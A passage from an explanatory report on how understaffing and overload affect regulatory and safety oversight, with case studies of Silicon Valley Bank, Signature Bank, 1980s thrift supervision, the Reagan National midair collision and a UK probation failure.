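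The evidence on how workload affects sorting is thinner than for patents or appeals. *Abandoning Deportation Adjudication*, an article in the Stanford Law Review, describes US immigration adjudicators under extraordinary pressure to rush, even if this means ignoring important evidence or relying on biased rules of thumb. Such behaviour would cause cases to be sorted wrongly, but the article doesn't show how many. To estimate that number, an office has to check a sample of the cases it has sorted.

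### Loss of experience

When experienced people leave, they take knowledge that is not in the files, such as which repairs have failed before or which managers are evasive. This may be one reason FAA inspectors overlooked repeated violations at SkyWest.

High turnover quickly raises the share of inexperienced staff in an office. If staff leave at the same rate whatever their experience, and the office replaces them immediately, the share with less than two years in the job is 1 − (1 − annual loss rate)². This share is 24% at the 13% loss rate reported for the FDA's clinical inspectors. At a 25% loss rate, it would be 44%, with no change in headcount.

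It is less clear how much decisions improve with experience. In the patent data, examiners who stayed at grade GS-14 for nine years or more had grant rates over five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. They also made relatively more obviousness rejections, which are time-consuming, and this suggests that they learned to find better grounds for rejection. But the same study estimates that grant rates rise by about seven percentage points between an examiner's first two years and the next two, and only then start to fall. So it does not show that experience makes examiners stricter at every stage.

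Frakes and Wasserman question the common belief that retaining examiners is vital to patent quality. Their estimates imply that the grant rate of a GS-14 examiner with over 14 years' experience is about 10 percentage points higher than it was when the same person was a GS-7 recruit. This is because the office gives the veteran half as much time per application. An employer can use experience to get better checks or faster ones, and the Patent Office seems to have demanded more speed than the experience could provide.

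Two features of patent work make this a poor argument for tolerating turnover elsewhere. Patent examiners work mainly from documents, so local knowledge probably matters less to them than to someone who inspects a factory. A senior colleague also has to review every decision by an examiner in the lower grades, and nobody is qualified to do that if the senior people leave.

Some turnover may be useful. In the food-safety data, inspectors who returned to a restaurant tended to cite fewer violations than inspectors who were new to it (a correlation of −0.14). The restaurant may have fixed what the inspector cited before, but the inspector may also have become used to its faults. Rotating experienced inspectors between sites gives each site a new inspector without losing staff. Hiring lowers average experience at first, so recruits cannot solve this problem quickly.

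### Rare problems

Hiring helps much less when staff are looking for something they almost never find. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments with an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray baggage searches, suggests that as targets become rarer, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide faster that nothing is there. They also seem to demand stronger evidence before they report a target.

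Demanding stronger evidence can be reasonable. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 bags, 100 contain weapons. The example assumes that how suspicious a bag looks follows a bell curve for each group, and that the averages for bags with and without weapons are three standard deviations apart. The table compares the thresholds at which a screener misses 7% and 30% of weapons.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
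|---|---|---|
| Weapons missed | 7 | 30 |
| Harmless bags flagged | 631 | 66 |
| Total errors | 638 | 96 |

The higher threshold cuts the total number of errors by 85%. In general, someone who wants to minimise the cost of errors should flag an item if:

likelihood ratio > (share of harmless items ÷ share of dangerous items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the item's appearance would be if it were dangerous than if it were harmless. The first term on the right is 1 when half the items are dangerous and 99 when 1% are. In the second case, the lower threshold is still sensible if a miss is about 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. In safety work it often is, but the overseer experiences the two errors differently. A screener has to deal with every false alarm and may never learn about the weapon that got through. Huang quotes Justice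 Robert Jackson's 1953 warning that someone searching a haystack may come to feel "that the needle is not worth the search".

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which trained radiologists and US airport security officers also missed more targets when targets were rare. Targets are very rare in their real work. For example, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America. Baggage screeners have missed up to 95% of the weapons in some tests, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That figure does not isolate the effect of rarity, because it comes from the field, where concealment, training and equipment also affect detection.

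Laboratory attempts to fix the problem provide the best evidence that extra staff would not solve it. The paper on individual differences lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together, neither of which helped. Only inserting short bursts in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right worked, and this also increased false alarms. The newer paper on motivation and feedback reports that both can reduce the effect, so some progress may be possible without slowing the work.

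When two people search separately, the second can catch what the first missed. If each misses 30% of targets and their errors are unrelated, they would together miss only 9%. The true figure will be higher, since a target that is hard for one person is usually hard for the other. Separate searches need about twice the staff, so hiring can reduce misses here without making either person more alert. In breast screening, inserting test images with known answers did no better than this kind of double reading, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

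Rarity makes only some faults harder for most inspectors to find. The food inspectors found 2.4 violations per visit, so they had plenty of practice with ordinary ones. An inspector who finds loose paperwork every week and a cracked engine part once in ten years is more likely to overlook the crack. For the same reason, an industry's remaining faults become harder to find as the industry improves.

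### Long periods of monitoring

Concern about fading attention began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked air force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made a double jump. Their performance also dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It has led to rules that limit continuous work, such as a limit of 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening.

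Mackworth's observers had only one clock to watch, so having too many tasks cannot explain why they missed more signals over time. Researchers have attributed this vigilance decrement to too little stimulation as well as to too much effort. Adding staff to a quiet control room can therefore be counterproductive if it leaves each person with even less to do.

The evidence from real work is much weaker than the rules suggest. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found 608 studies of the subject in a medical database, but only four took place in real working conditions. The paper's own study is the fifth and by far the largest.

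| Setting | Who took part | What happened with time on task |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime radar | Number not reported | Detection fell after 30 to 45 minutes |
| Air traffic radar | 16 operators | No decline |
| Airport baggage | Screeners working 20 minutes, or up to 60 with optional breaks | No difference between the groups |
| Breast screening, Norway | 148 radiologists, 610,104 women | 5% fewer cancers found and 19% fewer false alarms over 100 cases |
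| Breast screening, England | 360 experts, 1,069,566 women | No significant change in cancers found, fewer false alarms |

In the English study, the share of women whom experts asked to return for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference is equivalent to 28,400 women. The time experts spent per woman also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. The researchers checked that this was not due to the order of the cases, using sessions in which two experts read the same images in opposite orders. They conclude that screening services should stop limiting session lengths and let experts work without interruption for as long as they choose.

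This is good evidence that a steady run of cases can improve performance, but the study does not rule out a small decline in detection. Its central estimate is that every five extra cases multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998. Over 100 cases, this compounds to about 4% fewer cancers found, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% fewer to 2% more. The Norwegian estimate of 5% falls within that range. Both studies may well have found that experts gradually demand more evidence before they raise an alarm. The English authors suggest a shift of this kind.

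The experts also chose their own pace and could stop when they felt tired, so the results do not show that compulsory long sessions are safe. The results are most relevant to overseers who read files or look at still images. An air traffic controller watches a changing scene and cannot pause it, and a signal visible for a few seconds is easier to miss than a tumour on a screen. Rotation and regular breaks still seem sensible for that kind of work. They require enough people to cover the breaks, but doubling the staff would not stop attention from fading during a shift.

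### Trust in automated aids

A computer that flags suspicious items can relieve an overloaded overseer, but people may start to check only the items it flags. Psychologists call this automation bias.

Suppose a tool detects 90% of faults and an inspector alone detects 80%. If the inspector searches every item independently, and the tool's errors are unrelated to the inspector's, only 2% of faults escape both (0.10 × 0.20). If the inspector checks only the items the tool flagged, at least 10% escape. The organisation's records may look the same in both cases, because every item has had an automated check and has an inspector responsible for it.

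Overload makes inspectors more likely to check only the items a tool flags, since this is the obvious way to save time. But the habit can persist even when there is plenty of time, because a good tool makes few errors. If the tool overlooks a fault in one item out of 1,000, an inspector who rechecks everything will almost always find nothing and has good reason to lose interest. This is a particular concern when people approve AI agents' commands and nearly all the commands are harmless.

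The size of the effect depends on the tool and on how the office uses it. As a precaution, inspectors can record their own judgement before they see the tool's. This preserves the independent search but gives up the time that the tool was supposed to save.

### Finding out which errors an office is making

A manager cannot tell from error rates alone what caused the errors. They can learn more by changing one condition at a time, preferably on randomly chosen cases.

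| Suspected error | Test | Would more staff help? |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried decisions | Allow double the usual time for some cases | Yes |
| Weaker visits late in the day | Put visits in random order | Yes, or a more even schedule |
| Deference to the first decision | Hide that decision from some reviewers | Yes |
| Wrong sorting | Fully inspect some low-risk cases | Yes, if they work on the sorting |
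| Lost experience | Send a new and an experienced inspector to the same site separately | Only after several years |
| Missed rare problems | Plant known faults among ordinary cases | Little, unless two people search separately |
| Fading attention | Compare planted faults found early and late in a shift | Only enough to cover breaks |
| Too much trust in a tool | Plant faults that the tool fails to flag | Little |

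Doubling the time allowed is probably the most useful of these tests for a staffing decision. If people find many more problems with the extra time, the office has a strong case for hiring. If they find the same number, more staff might still shorten the queue but would not make the checks more accurate.

Airports routinely add simulated threats to X-ray images, which is easy because nobody has to hide a real weapon. Planting faults in a factory is harder, because someone would have to create a harmless fault and make sure to remove it afterwards. Detecting a change in the miss rate also takes a fair number of planted faults. With 50 in each of two periods, an office can usually distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 30% one, but not from 15%. Planting faults can also change the miss rate itself. If 5,000 images contain 50 real threats, adding 50 false ones doubles the rate at which screeners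 encounter a target, so they will probably miss a smaller share than they would on an ordinary day.

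## Judging whether understaffing contributed to a failure

The tests in the last section need an office that is still running, where a manager can change one condition and compare the results. After a bank collapses or two aircraft collide, an investigator has only one outcome to study and cannot rerun events with more staff. Investigators often find that the overseers were understaffed, and four questions help them judge whether more staff would have prevented the failure.

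- Had the load risen relative to effective staff? The figures should cover the team responsible for the failed organisation as well as the whole agency.
- Did staff skip required work, or do it less thoroughly, because of the shortage? Offices also skip work because of a policy, a confusing procedure or a pandemic, and hiring would not have changed those.
- Would that work probably have found the fault? The investigator should judge this from what overseers could have known at the time, and from how often the same check finds the same fault elsewhere.
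- Would anyone have acted on the finding in time to prevent the harm? The best evidence is usually what happened to earlier findings.

A yes to the first question alone proves little, because a shortage affects every site that an office oversees and most of them do not fail. The other three questions concern steps that must all happen for full staffing to prevent the failure, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a cracked boiler explodes at a factory after an understaffed inspectorate skipped its yearly visit. With enough staff, the probability of a visit would have been 0.9. The inspector would have had a 0.5 probability of noticing the crack during the visit, and the owner would then have had a 0.6 probability of repairing it in time. The chance that full staffing would have prevented the explosion is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27%.

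Someone trying to prevent the next explosion should take a 27% chance seriously, but a court asking whether the shortage more likely than not made the difference would answer no. If the owner had already ignored two warnings about the boiler, the last probability might be 0.1 and the result under 5%. Investigators can rarely estimate these probabilities well, but even rough estimates show which step in the chain was least likely.

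### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. It put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a sale of securities and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The workload of the Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, had clearly grown. Between 2016 and 2022, banking assets rose by 37% while its supervision headcount fell by 3%, so each supervisor had about 41% more assets to oversee (1.37/0.97 = 1.41). Work per supervisor probably grew by less than that, because of the economies of scale that Eisenbach and colleagues estimated. If the number of banks did not rise, hours per supervisor grew by no more than about 25%. Inflation also accounted for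 some of the growth in assets.

These figures cover all the banks the Federal Reserve supervised, most of which survived, so the figures for SVB itself are more informative. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, from $71 billion to over $211 billion, which by the same estimate would require almost twice the supervisory hours. But the hours examiners spent on SVB fell between 2018 and 2020, according to the Federal Reserve's inspector general.

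Supervisors also did some of the work late or not at all. They cancelled examinations during the pandemic, and they did only limited reviews of SVB's liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who want their money back) because the guidelines for smaller banks required no more. When SVB outgrew that category in February 2021, it needed a new supervisory team, which the Federal Reserve started to staff only after the move.

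Few of these gaps resulted simply from understaffing. The pause in examinations was a response to the pandemic. Staff told the reviewers that they had not increased their scrutiny as SVB approached the $100 billion threshold because senior officials worried about applying large-bank requirements too early. A larger team with the same instructions might have acted in much the same way.

#### Known problems that nobody forced the bank to fix

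Supervisors already knew about many of SVB's weaknesses. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, and the Federal Reserve had issued 54 since 2019. Six of the open findings concerned liquidity and had been open for sixteen months, since 2 November 2021. The oldest open finding, on the oversight of the bank's technology, was from June 2019.

Supervision of interest-rate risk was worse in one respect. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, supervisors identified deficiencies during their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were still preparing to downgrade the bank's rating for this risk when it failed.

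More staff could have shortened some of these delays. If the new team had been ready in February 2021 instead of taking over that July, it might have issued its liquidity findings about five months earlier. But SVB left those findings unresolved for 16 months, so five more months would have helped only if supervisors had also forced a correction sooner. By 2022, rising interest rates were already reducing the value of the bonds, and SVB could not have avoided that loss by selling them afterwards.

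The list of findings also suggests that supervisors focused on the wrong risks. Of the 31 open findings, 13 concerned computer systems or data, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examination had come to resemble management consulting, and that examiners needed to concentrate on core financial risks. Adding examiners with the same priorities might only have increased the number of findings.

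#### The two official accounts

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review seven weeks after SVB failed. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, oversaw the review and called it a "self-assessment", although the people who carried it out had not supervised SVB. Barr and the inspector general both held the bank's managers and directors primarily responsible but disagreed about why supervision had failed.

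| | Federal Reserve's review | Inspector general's report, as summarised by Davis Polk |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the 2018 law that relaxed bank rules | A major cause of weak supervision | Reduced scrutiny only while SVB had $50–100 billion in assets |
| Less assertive supervision under Barr's predecessor | A major cause | Not listed as a cause |
| Examiner hours and expertise | Staff numbers lagged behind the industry | Too few hours for SVB, and examiners used to smaller banks |
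| Handover to the large-bank team | Late and unplanned | Late and unplanned |
| Interest-rate risk | Seen, but acted on too slowly | Too little scrutiny, because the team concentrated on risk-management processes |

The disagreement affects how much blame to put on staffing. If Barr was right that supervisors felt pressure to gather more evidence and reduce the burden on banks, extra examiners would have worked under the same pressure. In the inspector general's account, staffing mattered more, especially before 2021. In March 2019, for example, examiners missed SVB's poor management of liquidity. If experienced large-bank examiners had detected it then, the bank would have had four years to correct it.

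Even in this account, part of the problem was how the Federal Reserve assigned its examiners. Supervisors believed they should keep to a recommended number of examination hours, which came from a method that was designed for community banks and made no allowance for rapid growth. Moving hours from a safer bank to SVB might therefore have achieved as much as hiring more examiners.

There are reasons to doubt both accounts. Barr's review blamed policies that his predecessor had introduced and that he wanted to tighten. Davis Polk, which advises banks, used the inspector general's report to argue against tighter rules for large banks. But the inspector general had more time and independence than Barr's reviewers, and the fall in examiner hours is easier to check than a change in culture. The main evidence for that change was staff interviews, and the reviewers found no formal policy behind it.

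The Federal Reserve's routine checks on its own supervisors were little help. Its board in Washington had rated the San Francisco office's supervision of these banks "Strong" or "Effective" every year since 2019. In 2022 it praised the new team supervising Silicon Valley Bank for its "superior ability".

The shortage of suitable examiners probably contributed to the late detection of Silicon Valley Bank's problems, mostly between 2018 and 2021. It is a much weaker explanation for what happened after that, when supervisors had identified the main risks. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

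### Signature Bank

The case that understaffing contributed is stronger for Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed two days after SVB. The FDIC supervised Signature, and since 2020 an average of 40% of the FDIC posts covering its region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. If temporary staff had contributed nothing, each permanent examiner would have had 1.67 times the intended load (1/0.6), so the actual load was lower.

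The FDIC's New York office could not adequately staff a team dedicated to Signature, and the shortage disrupted some targeted reviews, according to JD Supra. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reported that the FDIC blamed the shortage for its slow response. An agency has some reason to prefer that explanation, since it supports a request for more money and diverts attention from managers' decisions. However, the vacancies were real, and the FDIC has since planned to cut a fifth of its workforce.

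The FDIC also knew that Signature had serious and persistent deficiencies. It was considering a stronger response, possibly including enforcement action, that would come no earlier than the second quarter of 2023. It did not downgrade the bank's rating until the day before the failure.

Understaffing might have caused this delay. Formal action takes an examiner's time away from the next examination, so a short-staffed office can know about a fault and still be unable to press for a correction. To distinguish a staff shortage from reluctance to act, an investigator could check how long enforcement cases waited for staff and how long they waited for a decision. If a finished case waited six months for a senior official's decision, more examiners would not have shortened that wait.

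### Savings and loans without examiners

When a whole region suddenly loses examiners, researchers can compare hundreds of its institutions with similar ones elsewhere, which gives stronger evidence than one bank's history. This kind of loss occurred in the United States in the 1980s among examiners of savings and loans, or thrifts, which take deposits and mainly lend for homes.

Each regional Federal Home Loan Bank supervised the thrifts in its district. The ninth district's bank had always been in Little Rock, Arkansas, though Texas had wanted to move it since the 1950s. In 1983, after Arkansas had lost influence in Congress, the bank was ordered by vote to move to Dallas. The decision apparently had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts, so it works as a natural experiment.

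Most of the supervisors refused to move. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left, and most of the other 11 were junior administrators. Two field agents remained to monitor almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Hiring replacements was slow. In 1986 the head of the national agency finally sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations, as Kandrac and Schlusche describe.

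Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared thrifts that had lost their examiners with thrifts in other districts under the same rules. Those that had lost examiners made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because it took longer to close thrifts that were already insolvent.

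A regional recession is the obvious rival explanation, since much of the district's economy depended on oil. Kandrac and Schlusche tested for such differences by also looking at otherwise similar institutions that had a different supervisor and so kept their examiners, and they found none of the same patterns. According to the 2017 version of the study, the thrifts also stopped taking on more risk after the examiners arrived in 1986. Oil prices collapsed that year, which could have ended a lending boom anyway, but together the two comparisons make a convincing case that the loss of examiners increased risk.

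#### What the experiment adds to the four questions

The four questions cover only whether an overseer would have found a fault that already existed. Many of the thrifts' bad loans might never have been made under normal supervision, because managers lend more carefully when they expect an examination. Investigators will underestimate the effect of a shortage if they count only the faults that examiners would have discovered. They should also check whether the overseen organisation took more risk after it noticed that visits had become rare.

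At SVB, for example, managers changed the assumptions in their risk models so that the measured risks looked smaller, and removed protection against rising interest rates. A more demanding supervisory team might have discouraged both decisions. But supervisors were already criticising the bank's risk management, so one or two more of them would probably not have had much effect.

Averages from many institutions can also give an investigator a starting estimate for a single case:

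chance that full staffing would have prevented the failure = (failure rate with the shortage − failure rate without it) ÷ failure rate with the shortage

Eisenbach and colleagues, for example, estimate that doubling supervisory hours lowers the probability of severe stress by 2.3 percentage points, from 5.3%. If a bank that suffered severe stress had received only half the hours it should have, the chance that full staffing would have prevented the stress is 2.3/5.3, or about 43%. This assumes that the extra hours would never cause stress in a bank that would otherwise have avoided it. The details of the case should then change the estimate. For instance, a long list of ignored findings would lower it.

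The thrift study is less useful for estimating the size of the effect in ordinary shortages. The district lost more than three-quarters of its supervision department, including nearly everyone who visited thrifts, while the Federal Reserve's headcount fell by 3%. Dividing the effect of the first loss by 25 would not give the effect of the second, because a slightly understaffed office can drop its least useful work.

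*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* supports the same conclusion with evidence from a less extreme change. After a US regulator closed the field offices that supervised them, banks increased their cash payouts, borrowing and lending relative to similar banks in the same place at the same time. Supervisors could still monitor the banks from a distance, so losing local contact seems to matter even when somebody is still responsible for each bank. This is another reason for caution about replacing visits with remote checks, as the FAA did at United.

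### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on board died. One controller in the airport tower had been directing both helicopters and planes, and the national shortage of controllers looked like a plausible cause.

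However, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, concluded in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that combining the two positions "was not the result of insufficient staffing". According to the report, the tower had 28 certified controllers, the number authorised, although only 25 were available for shifts. It was below its staffing target, but enough people were on duty that evening. Three certified controllers and one who was still qualifying at the tower were on a break in the building. The supervisor told investigators that he could have staffed the two positions separately if he had thought it necessary.

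#### Work that staff could have done

Under the tower's procedures, a separate controller was normally supposed to handle helicopters from 10:00 to 21:30 on weekdays, but a supervisor could combine the positions. On the day of the accident, the positions were separate for only about 80 minutes. They were combined at 15:40 and still were when the aircraft collided at 20:48.

The controller's workload rose sharply just before the collision. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier, around the time he was handling 10 aircraft. The number later fell, then rose to 12 about 90 seconds before impact. His radio transmissions increased from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7 a minute in the last three minutes. If separate controllers had handled planes and helicopters, he would have had seven planes and a colleague would have had the five helicopters.

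The NTSB concluded that this colleague might have noticed the conflict earlier and given the helicopter crew a better warning. It was more confident that, in the last 20 seconds, the pilots could have acted immediately if the controller had issued either crew a standard safety alert with the other aircraft's position and a clear instruction. In air traffic control, unlike bank supervision, someone usually acts on a warning within seconds.

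The evening is therefore an example of overload without a staff shortage. More controllers on the roster would not have helped unless the supervisor had used them. He had been in charge for almost two and a half hours without relief, and the NTSB thought this, along with complacency, had probably made him less alert. Controllers were entitled to a break after two hours, but the rule did not cover supervisors.

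Staffing may still have contributed, for two reasons. Only four of the tower's six supervisors were available at the time, and a fuller roster might have made a break easier to arrange, though no rule required one. A long shortage can also make an emergency measure routine. The supervisor described combined positions as "standard", and staffing was one of the factors he was supposed to consider under the procedures.

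The NTSB could not determine why somebody had combined the positions that afternoon. In 2023 the tower had stopped requiring supervisors to log such changes, and in 2024 it dropped a rule that they record the reason. An office that wants to answer questions about staffing after an accident should keep these records, since each entry takes a supervisor less than a minute.

#### The causes ranked higher

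The NTSB listed the tower's workload as a cause, but after several others. It first listed the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations and evidence of collision risk. It also blamed the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The helicopter crew then failed to keep clear of a jet they said they could see.

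Most of these problems had existed for years, and controllers had repeatedly raised concerns about them. In May 2023, the facility that guides traffic towards the airport asked to reduce maximum arrivals on the main runway in good weather from 36 an hour to 32. A manager at the tower said district management had called the request "too political". After the collision, the FAA reduced the rate to 30.

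As at SVB, people had identified a hazard but the organisation did not act on it. The NTSB also lists an unsustainable arrival rate as a contributing factor, because it regularly strained the tower's staff. The FAA could have relieved that strain by accepting fewer flights, without hiring anyone.

### The murder of Zara Aleena

Jordan McSweeney attacked and killed Zara Aleena as she walked home in east London in the early hours of 26 June 2022. He had left prison nine days earlier, and the Probation Service was supervising him. The justice secretary asked the independent HM Inspectorate of Probation to review the case, and it published its *Independent serious further offence review of Jordan McSweeney* in January 2023.

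The inspectors found "excessive workloads" and vacancies in the London region. Six people in the responsible manager's team were absent in the week of the murder, and she was supervising an absent officer's high-risk cases. These staff almost certainly had too much to do, but three separate mistakes preceded the murder, and overload explains some of them better than others.

#### A risk rating that was too low

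The Probation Service had classed McSweeney as posing a medium risk of serious harm. The inspectors concluded that it should have classed him as high risk from February 2021, because of his history of violence, his possession of weapons in prison and allegations that later led to a restraining order. Officers had concentrated on his burglaries and thefts and considered each new piece of information in isolation.

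A high rating could have led to closer monitoring, a place in supervised accommodation and a faster response when he missed appointments. Failing to give him one was probably the most important mistake, but it is uncertain whether workload contributed to it. The private company that supervised him in 2021 had failed to reassess him after new charges, and prisons and probation staff shared information poorly.

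His case should have gone to a community probation officer after his sentence on 13 April 2022, but it did not formally reach one until 8 June, nine days before his release. The main reason was a complicated allocation process, in which the staff assigning cases did not know how much of his sentence he had already served. More staff following the same process would not have known this either.

Workload probably mattered more once the case had arrived. The manager who allocated it handled seven to ten allocations a day on top of running a team. Reading each file for 20 minutes would have taken her up to three hours and 20 minutes a day. She did not review the risk rating, and she gave the case to a newly qualified officer with little information about it. That officer also had an excessive workload.

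This officer was not the only one to make this mistake. In inspections of six London probation areas that year, inspectors judged that 7% of 137 medium-risk cases, or about ten people, should have been classed as high risk. Fewer than 0.5% of people on probation commit serious further offences, so most misclassified people do not go on to murder anyone. The sample does not establish whether overload caused the errors. The inspectorate could test this by comparing error rates between offices with high and low workloads.

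#### A late recall to prison

McSweeney missed appointments on 17, 20 and 22 June. The inspectors concluded that his officer should have started recalling him to prison on 20 June. The officer's usual manager was unavailable, and a stand-in with little time and little knowledge of the case suggested asking the police about McSweeney first. Managers also commonly gave medium-risk people further chances to attend.

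The officer sent a recall report to her manager on the afternoon of 22 June. Guidance required a signature within 24 hours, but the manager did not sign it until 24 June. She told inspectors that the delay was an oversight linked to her workload, and that the officer had only mentioned the recall in passing. The authorities revoked McSweeney's licence that afternoon, about a day and a half before the murder, and the police then had the power to arrest him.

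National data can give a rough idea of the delays' effect. Half of the people recalled are back in prison within three days of losing their licence. If the chance of arrest is the same every day, it is about 21% (1 − 0.5^(1/3)).

| | Extra time for the police to find him | Chance that the extra time would have led to an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Manager signs within 24 hours | 1 day | 21% |
| Officer also starts the recall on 20 June | 3 days | 50% |

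Both percentages are probably too high, because McSweeney had no settled address and nobody in the Probation Service knew where he was, although the police might have searched harder for someone rated high risk. The delay in getting the signature is the one most clearly due to workload, and removing it alone would probably not have prevented the murder. But overload also affected the decision on 20 June and contributed to the failure to review the rating, so the total effect of understaffing could have been considerably larger than the 21%.

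The inspectors described workloads as the backdrop to the mistakes and did not claim that more staff would have saved Aleena's life. They also repeated some recommendations from an earlier review of another offender, Joseph McCann, including one about sharing information between prisons and probation, a weakness the Probation Service had still not corrected.

### The four answers for each case

| Case | Had load risen relative to effective staff? | Did staff skip or thin required work? | Would the work probably have found the fault? | Would anyone have acted in time? |
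|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Yes | Yes, but largely because of policy and how managers assigned examiners | Earlier, perhaps, but supervisors already knew of many problems | Doubtful, since known problems stayed open for years |
| Signature Bank | Yes, with up to 40% of posts lacking permanent staff | Yes, because of the shortage | Supervisors already knew of serious problems | Uncertain, though more staff might have speeded up enforcement |
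| Savings and loans, 1983–86 | Yes, after almost all field staff left | Yes, because of the shortage | Yes, on average, and it would have deterred some risks | Yes, on average |
| Reagan National collision | Not on that shift, although traffic often strained the tower | Yes, but people were available to do it | Possibly | Probably, if the crews had received a clear alert |
| Murder of Zara Aleena | Yes | Yes, partly because of workload | Probably, since the evidence of high risk was in the records | Possibly, if the recall had started on 20 June |

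## Choosing a response when staff cannot keep up

An agency whose workload is outgrowing its staff can hire, choose its checks by risk, delegate or automate some of them, or limit the workload. Hiring is usually the slowest, because recruits can take years to qualify, so most agencies need at least one other response in the meantime. The choice depends largely on how fast each response works and whether anyone would notice the errors it introduces.

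### Hiring with fees from the industry

Charging the overseen industry a fee makes the agency's budget grow with its workload. If the fee for each application covers its review, an agency that receives twice as many applications can afford twice as many reviewers without arguing for them in the yearly budget. The money can arrive within a year, but the agency still has to find and train people.

The best-known example is US drug review. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 as a bargain in which drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the FDA commits to deadlines in return. The FDA had faced no deadlines for reviewing new drugs in the previous two decades, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the act, it has six months to review drugs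 that meet a vital need and, since 1997, ten months for most others. In 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million cost of new drug reviews, according to *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (KFF Health News).

The median approval time for a new drug fell from almost two years in the early 1990s to about one year by the end of the decade. Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal* describes more than a decade in which the FDA nearly always acted on time, although it later began missing deadlines again. The fees and the deadlines were introduced together, so the improvement doesn't show what fees would have achieved alone.

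#### Whether the deadlines made drugs less safe

The FDA approved 313 drugs between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within two months of the deadline. A 2008 study led by Daniel Carpenter found severe safety problems in 14% of those 97 drugs and 3% of the other 216. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that a drug was 2.7 times as likely to be approved in the two months before its deadline as in the two months after, and that drugs approved just before the deadline were three times as likely to be withdrawn from the market.

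These percentages correspond to about 14 drugs in the first group and seven in the second, so small errors in the data could change the result noticeably. If four of the 14 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 5%, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

FDA staff disputed the finding on these grounds, among others. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the follow-up study by Carpenter and colleagues contains clear errors and leaves out obvious alternative explanations. Using corrected data, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. They were defending their own agency's record, but others can easily check whether the data contained errors.

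Another explanation is that drugs with ambiguous evidence take longer to review and also cause more problems later, with or without a deadline. Researchers could test this by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with those approved just after. If ambiguous evidence explains the pattern, the later group should have at least as many problems.

The harm is therefore unproven, but the incentive that Carpenter and colleagues describe is real. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and Congress considers the FDA's punctuality when it renews the fees, whereas a poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does. Carpenter and colleagues' evidence from advisory committees suggests that reviews suffer most in their last stages, when the FDA settles label warnings and risk-management plans. An agency that accepts deadlines in return for fees should also measure the quality of its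 decisions, for instance by having a second team review a random sample of those made in the final weeks before a deadline.

Fees also direct staff towards work that someone will pay to speed up, which is probably one reason the FDA's drug staff have grown much faster than its food staff.

### Choosing sites by risk

An agency can prevent more harm with the same number of visits if it chooses better sites. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated the size of this gain with data from an OSHA programme that targeted dangerous workplaces but chose some of its inspections at random. Among the workplaces subject to random selection, those that were not inspected form a fair comparison group for those that were.

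Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. This implies that a workplace without an inspection had about 27 serious injuries in that time (2.4/0.09), so inspecting an average workplace would prevent far fewer than 2.4.

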